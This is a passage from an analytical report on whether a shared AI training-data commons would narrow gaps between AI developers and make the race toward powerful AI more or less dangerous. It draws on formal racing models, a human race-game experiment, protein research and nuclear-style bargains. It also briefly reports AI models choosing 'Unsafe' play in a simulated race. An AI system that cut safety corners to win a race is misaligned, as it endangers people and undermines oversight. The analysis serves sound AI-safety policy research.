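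But every corpus in the experiment was public, so anyone could have had that twelvefold gain by downloading the data. The experiment did not measure how much OpenAI's or Anthropic's private data adds. Patel and Han also suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have the capacity to absorb mediocre text that would crowd out better material in a small one. Their biggest training runs used 10^19 operations, about a ten-millionth of what a leading model might use.

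In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities, though he still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers often count better data as algorithmic progress, so his account doesn't separate the effect of data from that of algorithms. He also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. At the price used in the earlier estimate for Olmo 3, that many operations would cost about $330 million. Quite a few companies could afford this, so something other than the final training run must be keeping them behind. Private data may be one reason, along with unpublished methods and the computing needed for experiments.

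Developers' contracts give a rough price for text. In 2024 Google agreed to pay Reddit a reported $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. OpenAI then signed a deal with Reddit, and another with News Corp that the Wall Street Journal, a News Corp paper, valued at more than $250 million over five years. These sums are small beside spending on computing. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, so Google's annual payment to Reddit would cover about 13 hours of that spending.

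Prices are an imperfect guide, though. Reddit sold to both companies, so neither gained much of a lead over the other from its deal. And the data a company collects from its own users has no market price, because rivals can't buy it.

A pretraining commons would also not cover post-training. *There is no posttraining data commons* (Hall, 2026) explains why a similar resource for that stage would be much harder to build. Pretraining uses documents, which people had already put online in vast numbers for other reasons. Post-training increasingly uses tasks that a model can attempt repeatedly from the same starting point. Each task needs a simulated environment, a goal, tools and a grader that scores the result. Hardly anyone records their work in this form, except in software projects, which keep old versions of their code and tests.

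Even software yields few usable tasks. The original SWE-bench started with just over 90,000 code changes from 12 Python projects. Only about one in eight had been accepted into the project, fixed a described problem and changed a test. About 80 per cent of those 11,407 failed for technical reasons, such as missing packages, which left 2,294 tasks. OpenAI later hired 93 programmers to check 1,699 of them, who flagged more than two thirds for removal. A company that has paid for many thousands of good tasks would keep that advantage even if developers shared a pretraining corpus.

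Moonshot nearly tripled K3's score on its hacking tasks in the unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro without a new round of pretraining, which suggests that developers can gain a lot from assets other than pretraining data. Sharing that data would narrow the gap between developers but not close it. The companies that would gain most have chips and engineers but no large web crawl of their own.

### A race between two developers

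The best-known formal model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), suggests that a narrower gap often isn't good for safety. In the model, teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone.

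A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can still win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Its own AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ. If the follower accepts second place instead, it can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile whenever

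s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e

The leader knows this and won't choose more safety than Δ/e. The further ahead it is, the more caution it can afford.

Suppose company A has a capability of 0.9, including 0.3 from its private data, while company B has a capability of 0.5 and no private data. Enmity is 0.8 and the capability gap is 0.4, so A chooses a safety level of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If A's data goes into a commons, B's capability rises to 0.8 and the gap shrinks to 0.1, so A chooses a safety level of only 0.1/0.8 = 0.125.

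Sharing data widens the leader's advantage if the follower owns the better data. Suppose A's capability of 0.9 includes only 0.1 from data, while B's 0.8 includes 0.4. Once both have B's data, A rises to 1.2 and its lead grows from 0.1 to 0.4, so A can be more careful.

| Who has the better data | Gap before and after sharing | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader | 0.4 → 0.1 | 0.5 → 0.125 | 50% → 87.5% |
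| The follower | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0.125 → 0.5 | 87.5% → 50% |

The percentages show only which way the risk moves, because the inputs are invented and the model has no natural scale. The first row is more worrying for a commons because there the company with the best model also has the best text. The second could arise if a company with few chips but a lot of text shared its text with a company that had plenty of chips and engineers.

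Sharing data might also reduce enmity between developers. Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing this by building trust, sharing discoveries and joining projects. In the first row, enmity would have to fall from 0.8 to 0.2 just to bring the leader's safety back to 0.5. A data-sharing agreement would have to make bitter rivals nearly indifferent to which of them won, which is a lot to expect.

### More entrants

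A cheap, good corpus could also bring in new developers. Armstrong and colleagues give formulas for any number of teams, with each team's capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum. The table uses a maximum of 1 and keeps enmity at 0.8.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, including its own | 37.5% | 75% |
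| Only its own capability | 63% | 80% |
| Every team's capability | 59% | 79% |

The danger grows with the number of teams in every row. When all capabilities are public, this happens because the top two teams in a field of five are usually closer in capability than the teams in a two-team race. When teams know nothing about capabilities, adding teams lowers each one's chance of winning, so each has less to lose by taking risks that could ruin its own success.

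As an exception, extra teams can reduce the danger when capability matters far more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. With a maximum capability of 4 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

The model assumes a single prize and a single chance of disaster, but many AI companies make money at once, and they release several AI models a year. It also leaves out luck, so the team with the highest score always wins. It counts only the winner's safety, which makes the race look safer than one in which every company releases its own AI model.

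*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the last two assumptions for a race between two states. By its formula, when enmity is 0.8 and neither side knows its own capability, each side chooses 40 per cent less safety if the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's than if only the winner's counts. This is because each side bears the full disadvantage of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.

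### When it helps to know where rivals stand

Members of a commons would learn more about one another, if only because they would all know the contents of the shared corpus. In the simple model, knowledge can make things worse. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that its effect depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how surely a small lead brings victory. They write the chance of winning as

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

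where m measures decisiveness. With a lead of 0.1, a team wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6 and 99 per cent if m is 50.

Learning a rival's capability can ease a race or intensify it. Two sides that learn they are far apart compete less, because the follower has little hope of winning and the leader can be more careful. If they learn they are close, both cut corners on safety. In the main example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of capabilities is safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above it.

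They illustrate this with weapons and space programmes. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviets had 4 intercontinental missiles to their own 40. Secrecy had led the stronger side to race because it thought it was behind. The space race, by contrast, began when the launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, showed publicly that the two countries were close. These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it. The United States also kept building missiles after it learned how few the Soviets had, and had more than 1,000 by 1965, so ignorance can't have been the only cause.

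It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Several companies sell competing models and most customers can switch, which suggests that a small lead brings little advantage. But Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when progress is predictable. Developers can now forecast a model's strength fairly well from its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. A company that expected AI to take over AI research might also think that a lead of a few months would decide the race.

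In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), although doing so "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". He wants companies to adopt common limits based partly on loss, and to stop at each limit until they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's loss figures.

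Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous years. A rival that saw these figures might conclude that it had already lost the race or that it needed to speed up.

A commons could make such comparisons more reliable. OpenAI measured loss on text from its own code, which competitors can't use to test their models. The curators could set aside a few million tokens that no member trains on and measure the loss of every member's models on them. That would be a much smaller job than supplying the training data, and it might do more to support a joint slowdown. It would still miss much of a model's ability because, as Kaplan notes, pretraining loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. A company could stay within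 a limit on loss while improving its models through post-training.

### Openness and the option to pause

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) argues that if developers published their code and scientific ideas, the main difference left between them would be unequal access to computing power and data. The paper doesn't analyse a data commons, but its argument implies that sharing data as well would remove one of those two differences. Sharing data would have a smaller effect if algorithms stay secret, as they mostly do now.

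Bostrom's main concern is that developers in a tight race can't stop to make a system safe. Suppose a company has a working AI and needs another six months to build and test the controls. It can take that time if it leads by a year, but if it leads by only a month, a less careful developer would overtake it. A company also needs a comfortable lead to accept safety measures that make its system slower or less capable.

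Having more developers also makes a voluntary pause harder to arrange. If each developer independently had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to one, the chance that all of them would agree would be 73 per cent with three developers and 35 per cent with ten.

Bostrom also sees benefits in openness. It makes it less likely that a small group ends up in sole control of very powerful AI, which some readers may fear more than a hasty release. He favours openness about safety methods and goals, and partial openness that lets outsiders help with a project's safety work and supervise its plans. A commons could usefully distinguish between data thatTk improves safety and data that improves capability. Hazard filters, lists of test questions and warnings about poisoned pages help every member to be safe without speeding it up much, while clean text mostly makes a developer's models better at everything.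 Bostrom also co-wrote the racing model, so his worry about close competition isn't independent support for it.

### How competition affected protein research

Structural biology offers evidence from a real race. When several laboratories work on the same protein, the first to publish gets most of the attention. Hill and Stein used the Protein Data Bank to study how this competition affects the quality of the work. The archive records when a team collected its data and when it deposited the finished structure, along with standard measures of quality, such as how finely the data resolves a protein's atoms.

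The two economists estimated how much attention each protein structure was likely to attract, using only what scientists knew about the protein beforehand. They found that structures likely to attract more attention drew more competing teams, and that those teams finished faster and produced worse structures.

To check whether the pattern arose simply because important proteins are harder to work on, Hill and Stein looked separately at structural genomics groups, which receive public money to fill the archive and have less need to publish first. The pattern was much weaker among these groups, as expected if competition causes the haste. An early version of the study estimated the cost of improving the rushed structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

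Losing such a race harms scientists but rarely ruins them. In a companion study, Hill and Stein found that a team whose rival published first received about a fifth fewer citations and was 18 per cent less likely to publish in a top-ten journal. If a penalty of that size makes scientists cut corners, a company that might lose billions in sales would presumably feel more pressure to do so.

The study supports the idea that a bigger prize attracts more competitors and makes them hurry. It doesn't isolate the effect of sharing data, because the archive was open throughout and the economists compared one protein with another. Careful teams could also replace a poor protein structure later, whereas an AI developer can't recall a dangerous open-weight model after releasing it.

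### Fear of falling behind

The opposite view is that followers cause the danger. A company that is behind may skip tests to catch up, and sharing data with it would relieve that pressure. Some theory supports this view. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap between competitors is safer when enmity is low but more dangerous when it is high. If AI companies are bitter enemies, helping the weaker ones catch up might reduce the risk.

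*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simplified AI race. Participants played in pairs, and in every round each chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also gave a higher immediate payoff, whatever the other player did. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round.

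The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, or both players shared it if they tied. But a winner could lose everything. The probability of this rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Under the 60 per cent maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

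The data didn't support the main predictions, which the researchers had registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent. Their general willingness to take risks, measured separately, didn't predict their choices either.

The game's payoffs, set out in full in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), may help to explain the first result. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe each get 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once against such an opponent wins by half a step. Even at the highest maximum risk, that player has only a 10 per cent chance of losing everything and wins about 99 points on average. Because such a small lead decides the whole prize, the temptation to choose Unsafe is strong at every level of risk.

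After the main predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest pattern was that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Players who started with Unsafe also tended to keep choosing it.

The paper takes its title from falling behind, but its evidence on this is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect disappeared or reversed. The researchers also didn't assign players to be ahead or behind. A player's position resulted from earlier choices, so it may partly reflect the player's own tendencies.

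How players responded to their opponents matters more for a data commons. If developers cut corners because their rivals do, giving a follower better data won't make it more careful while the leader keeps cutting them. Letting companies see that their rivals are being careful would help more. Also, only the reckless winner suffered in the experiment, whereas an AI disaster would hurt many other people, so a company has less reason to hold back than the players did.

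Pham and colleagues had AI models play the game in groups of three to five. Unsafe play didn't rise or fall steadily with group size, so the results leave open whether more competitors make things worse. They are also weak evidence about companies, because different models behaved very differently and some could recite the rules while losing track of the score.

### Trading data for restraint

Sharing may reduce the danger if the recipient gives something up in return. Stafford and Trager model such a deal in *The IAEA Solution*, which takes its name from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries have given up nuclear weapons and can get help with peaceful nuclear technology. In the model, a follower likewise agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. No outside authority enforces the pact,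 so it lasts only while both sides do better by keeping it than by racing.

When the rewards for being first are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. Suppose, for illustration, that winning is worth 100 points and the follower would win a race 10 per cent of the time. Racing is then worth about 10 points to the follower, so a steady supply of discoveries worth 15 points would persuade it to stop. If its chance of winning were 40 per cent, the leader would have to offer discoveries worth more than 40 points, perhaps enough to give away its lead. If the chance were 1 per cent, a small offer would satisfy the follower, but the leader would have little reason to make it.

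The leader must also hand over benefits in instalments, or the follower could take everything and resume racing. A corpus released in regular versions suits this fairly well, but old versions keep most of their value, as the example of an expelled member showed, so the threat to withhold the next one is weak. Warnings, certificates and computing time would be better instalments.

Each side needs to be able to check that the other is keeping the bargain. It is hard for outsiders to check a promise to train more slowly, but much easier to check a promise not to publish the weights of a model that exceeds an agreed hazard score, because anyone can see a public release and test the model. A members' archive that offers data in exchange for restraint should start with promises of this kind.

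### What each design could do to the pace

An open corpus gives its publisher no bargaining power, because developers can download it without promising anything. It would mainly help entrants and followers. Few of them would catch up with the leaders, given what the leaders spend on computing, but having more companies close behind would still make it harder for a leader to pause. Since good open corpora already exist, one more would probably change the pace of the race only slightly. The effect would be larger if leading developers contributed their best private text, but they have little reason to do so.

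A members' archive could attach conditions to access, such as a minimum period of testing before release. Smaller companies that need the text are the most likely to accept. A leader that spends $10 billion a quarter on computing won't delay a model for three months to save its share of a €50 million budget. It might accept the same delay if its closest rivals were bound by it too, but the agreement's value would then come from the mutual delay, and the data would only be a convenient reason to sign. Agreeing on release dates also carries a much greater antitrust risk for competitors than agreeing on a filter, so a government would probably have to set or approve the testing period.

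The archive can avoid some of the danger in the racing model by attaching conditions to only some of what it shares. Safety filters, test questions and warnings could go to everyone, including companies that refuse any conditions, because withholding them would only make the race more dangerous. Newly licensed text, which adds to a member's general capability, could go only to members that accept the testing period.

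In theory, a sole-supplier trust has the most control over the pace of development. It could delay a new version of the corpus until developers had met agreed safety standards, and no licensee would gain by refusing to wait. But it would also give every licensee the same data, which would bring them closer together in capability. If the rules then failed, the trust would have produced the close race that Bostrom warns about.

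The rules would fail if developers could add other data unnoticed. The spot checks described earlier would include a single falsified stretch of training only 5 per cent of the time. To deter a developer that cared only about expected profit, the penalty would have to exceed 20 times its gain from cheating. If the extra data were worth $100 million, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion. The trust would need either much better detection or a government willing to impose fines on that scale.

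Even with perfect detection, the trust would control only one stage of development. A licensee could train longer on the version of the data it already had, or improve an existing model through post-training, as Moonshot did with K3. To set the pace of the whole race, the trust would also have to control computing power, and its authority would apply only in countries that had agreed to enforce it.
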